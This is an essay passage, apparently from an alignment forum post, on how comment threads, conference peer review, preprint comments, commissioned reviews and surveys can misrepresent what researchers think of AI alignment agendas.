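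A member of the LessWrong team replied, without much confidence, that agreement votes on posts would probably be pretty bad. An agreement vote treats a text as a single statement that is either true or false. This usually works for a short comment, but in the team member's view it almost never works for a post, which may contain a dozen claims. The user who wanted the change answered that karma already has the same defect. A reader who downvotes a post out of disagreement also reduces it to one number, and the author loses karma as well.

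People in the same discussion considered alternatives, such as requiring a reason for every downvote. The team member objected that people already downvote too little, and that requiring reasons for upvotes as well would make voting too laborious to be useful. Another alternative was to let readers react anonymously to particular sentences, which would solve the problem of multiple claims. The team member thought this would add too much to an already very complicated reaction system.

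The objection about multiple claims is strong for a post that surveys a whole agenda, but weaker for a post with one clear thesis, such as that researchers should stop working on sparse autoencoders. A reader who accepts that thesis but rejects one of the supporting arguments could vote "agree" and criticise the argument in a comment. The vote would record the reader's agreement with the thesis, which the comment alone leaves out. LessWrong authors can already get something similar by posting the thesis as a comment and asking readers to cast agreement votes on it, though readers who skip the comments will miss it.

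For perceived consensus, the case for agreement votes on posts seems stronger than the case against. A tally on a long post would be vague, and readers might wrongly take it as support for every claim in the post. But without a tally, readers judge consensus from comments and karma, which are also vague and have additional biases. The EA Forum already has agreement votes on posts, so it could be used to test whether they also make people less likely to express disagreement through karma. If they do, posts that defend unpopular views should have lost less karma to disagreement after the votes were introduced than before.

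### What to expect when researchers read critiques

Much of this evidence is about contested politics or bad behaviour. Donati and Song studied racial justice, Brady studied outrage, and Lee and colleagues asked about toxic comments. The accounts of vocal minorities draw on similar material. Feelings about political identity probably contributed to several of the results. In the survey experiment, for instance, opposing comments made Democrats much angrier than supportive comments did, while Republicans became slightly less angry. An alignment researcher who reads that a scalable oversight proposal has a gap is unlikely to react as strongly.

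The findings about selection and repetition are more likely to carry over. Enke's task involved only numbers, and participants lost money by getting it wrong. Weaver and colleagues attribute the repetition effect to familiarity, which affects people whatever the subject. Alignment researchers reading a critical thread will therefore probably overestimate how many of their colleagues agree with it, even if they stay calm and judge each objection fairly. A technical thread may make this more likely, because readers working through a difficult argument have less attention left for colleagues who haven't commented.

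Researchers also have better reasons to be influenced by comments than Donati and Song's participants did, since few of the Facebook comments gave any argument. An objection on the AI Alignment Forum might show that a method fails, and a reader who thinks less of the agenda afterwards has learned something. Donati and Song caution that effects may differ where comments are more informative. It would still be a mistake to infer from a sound objection that most people in the field have given up on the agenda, since that claim needs evidence about people who have not commented.

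Established researchers can partly check their impressions of a comment thread against other sources, while a student who has just discovered the field has only the thread. The researchers know some of the commenters, so they can tell when three objections come from one research group, and they hear from colleagues who never post. Those colleagues are not a random sample either, but they include people who agree and have nothing to add.

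Experience with forums may be less useful than knowing people for judging what others think. Lee and colleagues found no relationship between the time people spent on Reddit and the accuracy of their guesses about it, and practice with immediate feedback didn't help Enke's participants. Forum users get even less feedback, because threads don't show what all their readers thought.

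## Peer review and comments on preprints

Machine-learning conferences require reviewers to give an opinion even when they think a paper is fine and have little to add. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that 99.7% of submissions to NeurIPS 2021 had at least three reviews when authors first saw the reviews.

If every reviewer responds, the comment rate is 100% on both sides, so k is 1 and there is no selective response, though other kinds of selection remain.

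### The steps of a conference review

The large conferences follow roughly the same steps:

1. **Submission.** Authors choose where to send a paper. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 conference participants and found that 28% of authors sometimes avoid conferences such as ICLR, which publish rejected papers along with their reviews.
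2. **Bidding.** Reviewers look through the submissions and mark the ones they would like to review. Selection by interest enters here. Somebody who thinks agent foundations is a waste of time will probably not bid on a paper about it, unless they want to keep it out.
3. **Assignment.** Organisers match reviewers to papers, using the bids and each reviewer's expertise. Reviewers still have some influence over what they read, but they can't wait to see which papers annoy them.
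4. **Reviews and scores.** Each reviewer writes a review and gives a score before seeing the others. This step removes selective response, and it also stops early opinions from shaping later ones.
5. **Response and discussion.** The authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper. Reviewers can stay out of the discussion, so selection enters again.
6. **Decision.** An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, recommends acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs then compare the borderline cases.
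7. **Publication.** ICLR publishes every review, but NeurIPS publishes those of rejected papers only if the authors agree.

Public peer reviews can mislead anyone who uses them to judge how a research agenda is doing. At NeurIPS 2021, chairs rejected about three-quarters of submissions, and the reviews of those papers stayed private by default. The public reviews therefore make reviewers look more favourable than they were.

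### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

The chairs of NeurIPS have twice tested how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. They gave about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers and area chair, and compared the decisions. The 2021 committees did not know that another committee was judging the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
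| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have been different with other reviewers. This is better than chance, since committees choosing at random in 2021 would have rejected 77% of each other's choices. Many of the disagreements were narrow. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go up or down a level, and counting these near misses as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the chairs the other committee's reviews of the disputed papers. Of those who responded, 48% said the paper could have gone either way, 45% stood by their own decision, and 7% thought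 the other committee was right.

The two committees agreed least about the papers they liked most. One committee picked 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. For another 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee were unanimous about acceptance, but the two committees reached opposite decisions. A reader who saw only one committee's reviews of those papers would have had good reason to think that reviewers agreed about them.

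Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, traced much of the 2014 disagreement to differences of opinion between individual reviewers. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

**score = quality on which reviewers agree + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper**

The variances of the three parts of a score (reviewers' shared view of the paper, each reviewer's leniency, and individual opinion) were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Cortes and Lawrence find this unsurprising, because reviewers judge novelty as well as rigour. The pattern doesn't seem limited to NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* (2026) fits a statistical model to ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025, and its simulation with three reviewers per committee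 matches the 2021 rate of disagreement.

The 2021 figure may be slightly too high because some authors put less work into answering the reviewers who had given them lower scores. For 50 papers, they replied only to the more favourable committee.

Two or three reviews are a weak guide to what the field thinks of a paper, even if the reviewers are a fair sample. Suppose 60% of qualified researchers would accept a paper on scalable oversight. A majority of three randomly chosen researchers would still reject it 35% of the time, and all three would reject it 6% of the time. This is chance error, so unlike disagreement bias it shrinks as reviews accumulate. Averaging the scores of a hundred interpretability papers would remove most of it. The average still wouldn't show what alignment researchers think of interpretability, because the scores are machine-learning reviewers' ratings of individual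 papers.

Reviewers may also be better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 papers seven years later and found no correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their citation counts. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores received more citations. Citations are, however, a crude measure of a paper's worth.

### Authors' expectations and co-authors' disagreements

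Authors often feel that reviewers are unfairly negative, partly because they expect too much for their own papers. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which NeurIPS 2021 authors estimated their paper's chance of acceptance. The median estimate was 70%, although the question mentioned that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions in recent years. The actual acceptance rate was 25.8%. Estimates up to 35% were fairly accurate, but higher estimates were unrelated to the outcome, so an author who estimated 90% was no more likely to succeed than one who estimated 50%.

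Some authors may have exaggerated their estimates in case a reviewer saw them, although the organisers promised to keep the answers private. If the estimates were sincere, most rejected authors were surprised, and a surprised author can easily mistake an ordinary rejection for hostility to their agenda.

Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one paper and rejected another, authors disagreed with the outcome 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers disagreed with each other almost as often, 32% of the time, though they presumably knew the work better than any reviewer. Some disagreement between reviewers therefore probably comes from competent people valuing different things in a paper rather than from mistakes, and the field may not have a single opinion that reviews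 could measure.

The survey was voluntary, and its responses show how an outcome can affect who answers. Before the reviews came out, 27% of responses were about papers that the conference eventually accepted, close to the true rate. In a second round, after authors had read their reviews, the share was 40%. Part of the rise occurred because some authors with bad reviews had withdrawn their papers, and others with bad reviews may have been less inclined to respond. Authors with good reviews were therefore overrepresented in the second round.

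### Discussions between reviewers

After submitting their scores, reviewers behave a little more like forum users. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers posted a message in the discussion of only 30% of the papers they had reviewed. If the first reviewer to post sways the rest, the outcome could depend on who is most eager to post.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this at ICML 2020, another large machine-learning conference. They chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had differing reviewer scores. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative reviewer to join. For the other half, they reversed the order. The requests were followed often enough that the first speakers' initial scores differed widely, averaging 4.03 in the first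 group and 2.76 in the second on a scale from 1 to 6.

Speaking order had no clear effect on acceptance. The conference accepted 21% of the papers where the positive reviewer was supposed to go first, and 25% of the others. That difference is the opposite of what herding would produce, and it could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Stelmakh and colleagues could have missed a small effect, and they tested only extreme first speakers. Still, the result contrasts with the herding that followed an artificial upvote on the news-sharing site. Reviewers have read the paper and committed to a score before they hear from anyone else, which may make them harder to sway.

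The trial also provides a rough estimate of k among people who were asked to take part. The most negative reviewer joined the discussion of 84% to 87% of papers, depending on the group, and the most positive reviewer joined 79%. The ratio is about 1.1, well below the estimates for forums. Participation was probably so high and the gap so small because the organisers had emailed both reviewers and sent reminders. A gap remained even among people who had already agreed to review the paper.

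Discussion brought the reviewers' scores closer together, while the average stayed the same. The NeurIPS 2021 experiment suggests that the reviewers were not converging on the right answer. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion within each committee barely increased agreement between them. Someone who reads only the final scores will therefore underestimate how much researchers differ.

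### Whether reviewers lean negative

Reviewers may be too critical because criticism can make them seem intelligent. In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile edited book reviews from the *New York Times* into positive and negative versions. According to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023), readers rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent than the positive ones. The same article describes an earlier study in which people gave harsher ratings when they thought their audience had higher status than they did. Both results fit Yudkowsky's complaint that people in some circles object in order to look clever.

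But Amabile's experiment tested how readers see critics, so it doesn't show why critics write. The incentive should also be weaker in conference review, where neither the authors nor the public learn the reviewers' names, though a reviewer might still want to impress the area chair.

The review form has a more direct effect. ICLR reviewers fill in separate sections for strengths and weaknesses, so even a reviewer who loves a paper has to find something wrong with it. A person who skims the reviews for objections will therefore find some even for the best papers. The length of each section is still some guide to the reviewer's opinion, since *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) finds that reviews with higher ratings tend to have longer strengths sections and shorter weaknesses sections.

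Reviewers who reported more confidence tended to write more about weaknesses and give lower ratings. Perhaps experts notice more problems, or perhaps it is easier to be sure that a paper is bad than that it is good. Similarly, Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter, less confident and more favourable. Peer reviewers have to give an opinion even when their impression is vague and mildly positive, whereas people with such an impression would seldom comment on a forum.

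The scores give less support to the idea that reviewers lean negative. The ICML papers in the herding trial had an average initial score of 3.52 on a scale whose midpoint is 3.5, but this is weak evidence because Stelmakh and colleagues had picked papers that looked borderline. A reviewer could also think a paper competent and useful and still give it a low score, because NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions. On its 2021 review form, a 4 out of 10 meant "Ok but not good enough", and a 5 meant marginally below the standard for acceptance.

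Publishing reviews seems to make them slightly harsher, if reviewers describe their own behaviour correctly. In Rao and colleagues' survey, 12% said they were more critical at conferences that publish reviews, 6% said less critical, and about 80% saw no difference. But among those who strongly feared being identified, 26% said they were less critical and 17% said more. Some toned down their criticism to avoid public fights.

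Review scores, compared with the conference's standard, are a safer guide to how reviewers feel about a paper than the volume of criticism.

### Reviews written by AI

A review normally records the assigned reviewer's opinion, but many now contain text from a language model. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an analysis of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, which estimated that AI wrote 21% of them entirely and had some part in more than half. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) counts 18,789 submissions with ratings at that conference, or about four reviews each. If the fully AI-written reviews were spread at random, roughly 61% of these submissions received at least one.

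A review written by a model shows what the assigned researcher thinks only if they read the paper and agreed with the review. If several reviewers used the same model, their reviews may also repeat the same opinion, which readers may mistake for several independent ones.

Reviews written with AI err fairly consistently toward higher ratings. An analysis of 11,000 AI-generated reviews, also cited in the pre-screening paper, found their ratings more positive and less varied than those of human reviewers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a comparison in which AI-assisted ICLR reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. The difference is small for any single paper, but AI-written reviews should still make an agenda look somewhat more popular, and researchers somewhat more united about it, than human reviews would.

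Reviewers can use AI and still make their own judgements. At ICLR 2025, organisers sent reviewers AI-generated feedback on reviews they had already drafted, and 27% of those who received it made changes. The revised reviews were longer and clearer, and still gave the reviewers' own opinions.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes how conferences differ in their rules on using language models in peer review. ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use them, while NeurIPS 2025 banned them from the core work of reviewing. AAAI 2026 supplied labelled AI reviews alongside the human ones, so readers could set them aside. ICML 2026 used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who used a model after promising not to. It flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result, so even an explicit promise did not guarantee that a review was the reviewer's own work. The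 figures for ICML and ICLR are not comparable because their rules and detection methods differed.

### Comments on preprints

Commenting on preprints is also voluntary, and few readers do it. *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* (Malički, Costello and colleagues, 2021) found comments on only about 6% of the 56,427 preprints on bioRxiv, a server for biology. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) covered 2020, when the pandemic had drawn far more attention to preprints, and included medRxiv, a server for medicine. It still found comments on only 7.3% of 52,736 preprints. The comment sections of more than 90% of these preprints therefore contain no evidence of what readers thought.

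Authors write some of the comments on their own preprints. Malički and colleagues examined 1,983 preprints that had exactly one comment, and the preprints' authors had written 31% of those comments, usually to announce that a journal had published the paper. In the 2020 sample, authors wrote 11%. A comment count used as a sign of interest should leave these out.

Outside commenters were friendlier than the evidence from forums suggests. In the earlier study, 42% of their comments contained praise, 29% suggestions, 17% criticism and 16% a request for clarification, with some comments counted in several groups. Another 12% were full reviews of the kind journals commission. In the 2020 sample, 38% contained a compliment, 35% a question and 62% a "criticism, correction, or suggestion".

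The last figure looks much worse than 17%, but most of the gap may come from how the studies categorized comments. Carneiro and colleagues grouped suggestions with criticisms, while Malički and colleagues separated them by tone, a distinction their coders disagreed on more than any other. They counted "It would have been nice to cite" as a suggestion and "I beg to differ" as criticism, even though both comments recommended further references. Also, commenters cannot argue with each other on a preprint that has only one comment.

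Comments also vary with a preprint's subject. Among comments on 2020 preprints, 57% of those on papers unrelated to COVID-19 included a compliment, compared with 29% of those on COVID-19 papers. Commenters openly questioned a paper's conclusions in 11% of comments on COVID-19 papers and 4% of comments on the others. This resembles the finding that people argued with tweets about vaccines but not with tweets about smartphones. Comments on a paper arguing that an alignment agenda is hopeless may likewise be more critical and less complimentary than comments on a technical alignment paper.

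Both studies also support the idea that people comment when they have something to add. Only 6% of outsiders' comments in the earlier sample were pure praise, such as "Amazing work!". Most people who praised a paper also had a question or suggestion. Critical comments were longer and more specific than compliments. Carneiro and colleagues found that 65% of compliments were about the paper in general, compared with only one of the 694 critical comments.

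Although 62% of the 2020 comments contained a criticism, correction or suggestion, fewer than 9% explicitly questioned a conclusion of the paper. Counting every critical comment as opposition would therefore give about seven times as many opponents as counting only the comments that questioned a conclusion.

In the same sample, asking people for a full assessment of a paper, instead of leaving them to react to it, brought out more criticism and more praise. Of the 75 comments from organised efforts such as journal clubs, 74 contained criticism and 52% contained a compliment, compared with 38% of all comments that contained a compliment.

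Carneiro and colleagues left out 34 preprints with more than 20 comments, which may have been the most disputed. Neither study surveyed the silent readers, so neither can give a value for k.

### Public comments on OpenReview

OpenReview, the website that hosts reviews for ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, can also let outsiders comment on papers. At ICLR, anyone can comment during the review period, anonymously or by name. At NeurIPS, outsiders can comment only after decisions are released, and they must use their names. ICML allowed no public comments until 2025.

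In Rao and colleagues' survey, 24% of researchers were comfortable commenting under their own name on a paper they had neither written nor reviewed, 44% would comment only anonymously, and 32% were not comfortable commenting at all. Since critics have more to fear from signing than admirers do, k may well be lower under the NeurIPS rule than under the ICLR rule. If so, the same paper could attract different proportions of criticism at the two conferences just because their commenting rules differ.

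Some respondents complained that anonymity lets authors praise their own papers and lets rivals try to get them rejected. Those comments would distort the balance of positive and negative feedback in opposite directions, and readers can't tell how many there are. Other respondents said they rarely saw public comments at all.

In a survey that the organisers of ICLR 2025 sent to everyone involved in the conference, about 75% of respondents said that public reviews or comments on other people's papers were sometimes useful to them. Only about 30% of authors agreed that outsiders' comments had helped them improve a paper, compared with about 60% in a similar survey in 2013, when ICLR was new and much smaller. The 2025 respondents were volunteers, and people with strong opinions about open reviewing had the most reason to finish the survey.

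### Commissioned reviews of alignment work

Alignment researchers publish much of their work outside conferences, so it is often not peer reviewed. Funders have sometimes commissioned reviews themselves. The main advantage of peer review is that it gets opinions from people who would not have volunteered them. Commissioned reviews do this too, and they let the funder ask about the agenda as well as the paper.

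In 2016, Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI, whose main agenda was agent foundations. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and gave four to eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and one graduate student). Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers also read each of those four results. Two people reviewed the fifth result, which MIRI had not yet written up, after hearing it in person. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and at the end staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

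Open Philanthropy discussed with its advisers whether solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would make AI safer. It treated how much progress MIRI had made as a separate question, which the outside academics helped it assess. Commenters tend to mix the two questions, because someone who finds an agenda pointless has little reason to add that the mathematics is good.

The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper was a clear exception and another received very mixed reviews. The advisers thought the whole output was about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They generally didn't think solving these problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, but some saw significant value in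 versions of the agenda.

Much of this is lukewarm opinion, which people seldom post on a forum. Several people gave it when asked directly, and it was more useful to a funder than enthusiasm or harsh criticism would have been.

The reviews did not settle the matter. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence about the work. The belief was also convenient for MIRI, although MIRI (2016) later described the criticisms as generally reasonable. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, called the reviews a very valuable record of experts' responses. Soares had not expected the advisers' written reviews to count for so much in the decision.

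Among the advisers, Paul Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. But people who find a problem promising are also more likely to spend years on it, so experience and optimism would be correlated even if experience didn't improve anyone's judgment.

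Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It decided to give something partly because it doubted its own assessment and valued having varied approaches in the field. The following year, it recommended $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017). Neither grant accurately reflected its opinion of agent foundations.

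Open Philanthropy used a more uniform procedure to review a 2021 report by one of its researchers, Joe Carlsmith, on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* splits the argument into six premises, estimates a probability for each, and multiplies them to reach about 5% by 2070. In a questionnaire, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own rough probabilities, reasoning that even these are clearer than words such as "plausible". Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and an academic computer scientist, let Open Philanthropy publish their comments, and a table lists their probabilities and main objections side by side.

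A count of critical reviews can group together reviewers who disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the author. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares disagrees with the report at length, but accepts its conclusion that the risk is at least 5% and considers that figure much too low. Soares's own estimate was above 77%, about fifteen times Carlsmith's. Sorting responses by tone would put this review with those of people who think the risk is negligible.

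A drawback of asking everyone the same question is that they all adopt the author's framing. Soares and another reviewer objected to treating catastrophe as something that happens only if every premise holds. Multiplying many probabilities tends to produce a low number. For example, six premises at 80% each give 26%. If the argument had listed everything that must go right for humanity to survive, the same people might have given higher estimates of the risk. When the forecasting company Good Judgment later gave a similar survey to 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, it added a question about this problem.

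Reviewers could also withhold some of their views. The questionnaire stated that Carlsmith would see their answers by default, though they could send private remarks separately. An economist who reviewed the report declined to make the review public. The published table therefore includes only reviewers whom Open Philanthropy chose and who agreed to appear in it.

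## Surveys of researchers' views and of their guesses about colleagues

Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers what they thought of Carlsmith's argument, but not what they expected the rest of the field to think of it. A survey that asks both can show whether researchers know each other's views. Each respondent gives an opinion, for example on whether interpretability is promising, and then predicts how the other respondents or the whole field will answer. If 60% of respondents favour an agenda and the average guess is 35%, the perceived consensus is wrong, at least about the people who responded.

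### Pluralistic ignorance and false consensus

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a research review, distinguishes it from the false-consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people agree with us. False consensus appears as a correlation between people's own views and their guesses about others' views, whereas pluralistic ignorance appears as a gap between the average guess and what the group actually thinks.

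Suppose 60 of 100 researchers favour an agenda. If the supporters guess that 70% of the group favours it and the opponents guess 50%, there is false consensus, but the average guess is 62%, which is nearly right. If everybody guesses 35%, there is pluralistic ignorance without false consensus. If the supporters guess 45% and the opponents guess 25%, the group shows both, as real groups often do. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, people of every political orientation underestimated how many Americans supported climate policies, but the very conservative were further off (33%) than the very liberal (22%).

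The review traces many cases of pluralistic ignorance to unusually visible people. People can't observe every member of a large group, so they judge it by the members they notice, and those most willing to speak tend to hold the group's distinctive values most strongly. A 1972 study at Vassar, a liberal American college, found that students thought their peers were more liberal than they were, apparently because the most liberal students and staff were the most vocal. In a vegetarian dormitory, one very strict and visible resident seems to have made others overestimate support for strict rules.

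The error also occurs in small groups where everyone can see everyone else. Confused students often stay quiet in a lecture because they fear looking stupid, and each assumes that the others are quiet because they understand. Similarly, a forum reader who privately doubts a post may see no objections and assume that nobody else doubts it.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, about 32 controversial statements. They worried that researchers learn about their own field from invited talks, panels and social media, which amplify "already-prominent and controversial voices". A researcher who misjudges the field's views might waste effort defending a position that nearly everyone holds, or base an argument on a premise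 that few accept.

The survey ran in May and June 2022. Its target population was everyone who had co-written at least two papers for the field's main family of conferences and journals in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 belonged to this population, about 5% of its 6,323 members. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement on a four-point scale with no neutral option, though they could decline to take a side. They then guessed what percentage of the target population would agree, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged the guesses using the midpoint of each range.

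The average guess was wrong by about 12 percentage points. The first five rows below show the largest gaps, and the rest are for comparison:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should make more use of insights from other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
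| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers | 86% | 64% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| Most research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track | 42% | 35% |
| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
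| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

The most striking error was about scaling, where respondents thought their colleagues were almost evenly divided over a view that only about one in six held. They were much better at recognising real controversies. They knew that the field was split on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and on whether language models can understand language.

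Michael and colleagues also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, which 33% chose. Only 12% predicted that this would be the most popular answer.

### Possible reasons for the gaps

One explanation is that people shift uncertain guesses towards the middle, which would produce errors even if no group were especially vocal. In YouGov polls, Americans guessed on average that 21% of adults are transgender, when the true figure was 0.6%. For 23 of the 32 statements in the NLP survey, the guesses were closer to 50% than the real figure was.

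Psychologists disagree about how far uncertainty explains why people overestimate the size of small groups. According to Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate* that uncertain people shift their answers towards the group sizes they expect in general. Kardosh and Sklar argue that people also notice and remember rare groups more, so a small group seems larger even before anyone asks them to estimate its size. Researchers who believe that scaling will solve everything could easily be such a group.

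The survey gives a rough way to separate the two. On four other statements, between 86% and 89% of respondents agreed, and the average guess was 41% to 61% of the way from the real figure to 50%. If guesses about scaling had shifted towards 50% by the same proportion, they would have averaged between 31% and 37%. They averaged 47%, so 10 to 16 points of the error seem to need another explanation. A shift towards 50% also cannot explain why respondents expected only 42% to agree that linguistics or cognitive science would inspire one of the most-cited systems of 2030, when 61% did.

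The guesses could also have been accurate for the field if the sample was unrepresentative. Michael and colleagues compared respondents' answers with guesses about the target population, 95% of whom did not respond. Americans were overrepresented (58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the association's members), 73% of respondents worked in academia, and more than three-quarters followed or posted on NLP Twitter. People in industry may be keener on scaling. But for 47% of the field to believe in scaling when 17% of respondents did, everyone else would have had to be about 4.3 times as likely to respond as believers, a much larger difference than the one that skewed the *Literary Digest* poll.

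Respondents underestimated agreement with seven of the eight statements that criticised the field, and overestimated agreement with the other by one percentage point. For example, half of them thought that most research on explainable models was on the wrong track, but they expected only 36% to think so. The eight statements were that private firms have too much influence, that most of the research is dubious, that there is too much focus on scale, that there is too much focus on benchmarks, and, for each of four research programmes, that it is on the wrong track. The errors do not suggest that seeing too much criticism made researchers overestimate how many colleagues are critical, because that should have made them overestimate agreement with these statements.

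Some evidence points the other way. Respondents thought 27% of their colleagues would deny that NLP had been good for the world, but only 11% did. Wording may also have contributed to both results. Respondents underestimated agreement with 24 of the 32 statements, whether or not the statements were critical, perhaps because a strongly worded claim is easier to agree with than people expect. Michael and colleagues accept that framing may have affected the answers.

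The errors about scaling fit the worry about prominent voices better. The survey took place soon after several widely discussed results from very large models, and Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling did not reflect the NLP community's views. A few well-known laboratories could have made scaling look popular even if most comments about it were critical.

### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

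AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people. Respondents described themselves, completed several personality questionnaires, and rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements came first in the form "I think X" and later as "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X". Respondents also rated how promising they found various research directions and predicted how the community would rate them.

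| Subject | Respondents' own views | What they expected of the community |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising research directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | Much the same order |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Capabilities and alignment work as mutually exclusive goals | Most disagreed | Most would agree |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not very hopeful |
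| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favour | Lukewarm |

The research directions came from an earlier edition of Arb Research's *Shallow Review*. Respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, followed by practical work on controlling models, such as fine-tuning them and preventing deception. They were less excited about getting AI systems to solve alignment, and least excited about theory, which included provably safe designs. Respondents predicted this order very accurately.

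Some people object to alignment research that might also advance capabilities, meaning that it might make AI systems more powerful. Respondents generally disagreed with the statement that nobody should do such research. Since most of them also supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents thought capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment research would make little difference to the pace.

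Respondents were hopeful about alignment research, but most doubted that it was on track to solve the problem before AGI. These views are compatible if respondents expect significant progress but not a full solution. They were still more hopeful than they thought their colleagues were, so someone who avoids the field because it seems to have given up may be reacting to a pessimism that most of its members don't share.

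Berg and colleagues say they asked for predictions to look for results like the false-consensus effect, in which people assume that others agree with them. But the errors they found are gaps between the group's average view and its average guess about that view, so they are examples of pluralistic ignorance. Researchers who didn't expect AGI in the near future thought that their colleagues did, which is the opposite of false consensus.

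### What the accurate ranking shows about agendas

The result for research directions counts against a strong claim that public feedback misleads alignment researchers about each other's views of agendas. If comment threads had badly distorted respondents' impressions of their colleagues' views, their guesses should have put the directions in the wrong order. Most respondents had found the survey through a forum, so threads could have misled them.

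Other evidence suggests that the order itself was about right. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI safety and security research. Practical work on evaluation and monitoring again ranked above theory, and six of the ten most promising areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Some areas near the top were rated by only four people, so their exact positions mean little, but the broad pattern matches AE Studio's.

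One possible reason the researchers ranked the directions well but did badly on other subjects is that, for the directions, they had better evidence than comments. They can see which problems their colleagues work on, which papers they publish and which jobs are open. They can't tell from a colleague's publications whether that person expects AGI within five years or feels hopeful about alignment, so those guesses depend more on what people say.

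The result is compatible with a weaker kind of distortion. Suppose that 20%, 40% and 60% of readers reject three agendas. With a k of 4 for all three, critics would make up 50%, 73% and 86% of the commenters. A reader who assumed that commenters were representative would greatly overestimate opposition to every agenda but would still rank the agendas correctly. The survey is therefore good evidence against large differences in k between broad research directions, which self-silencing might produce, but weaker evidence against a bias that affects them all.

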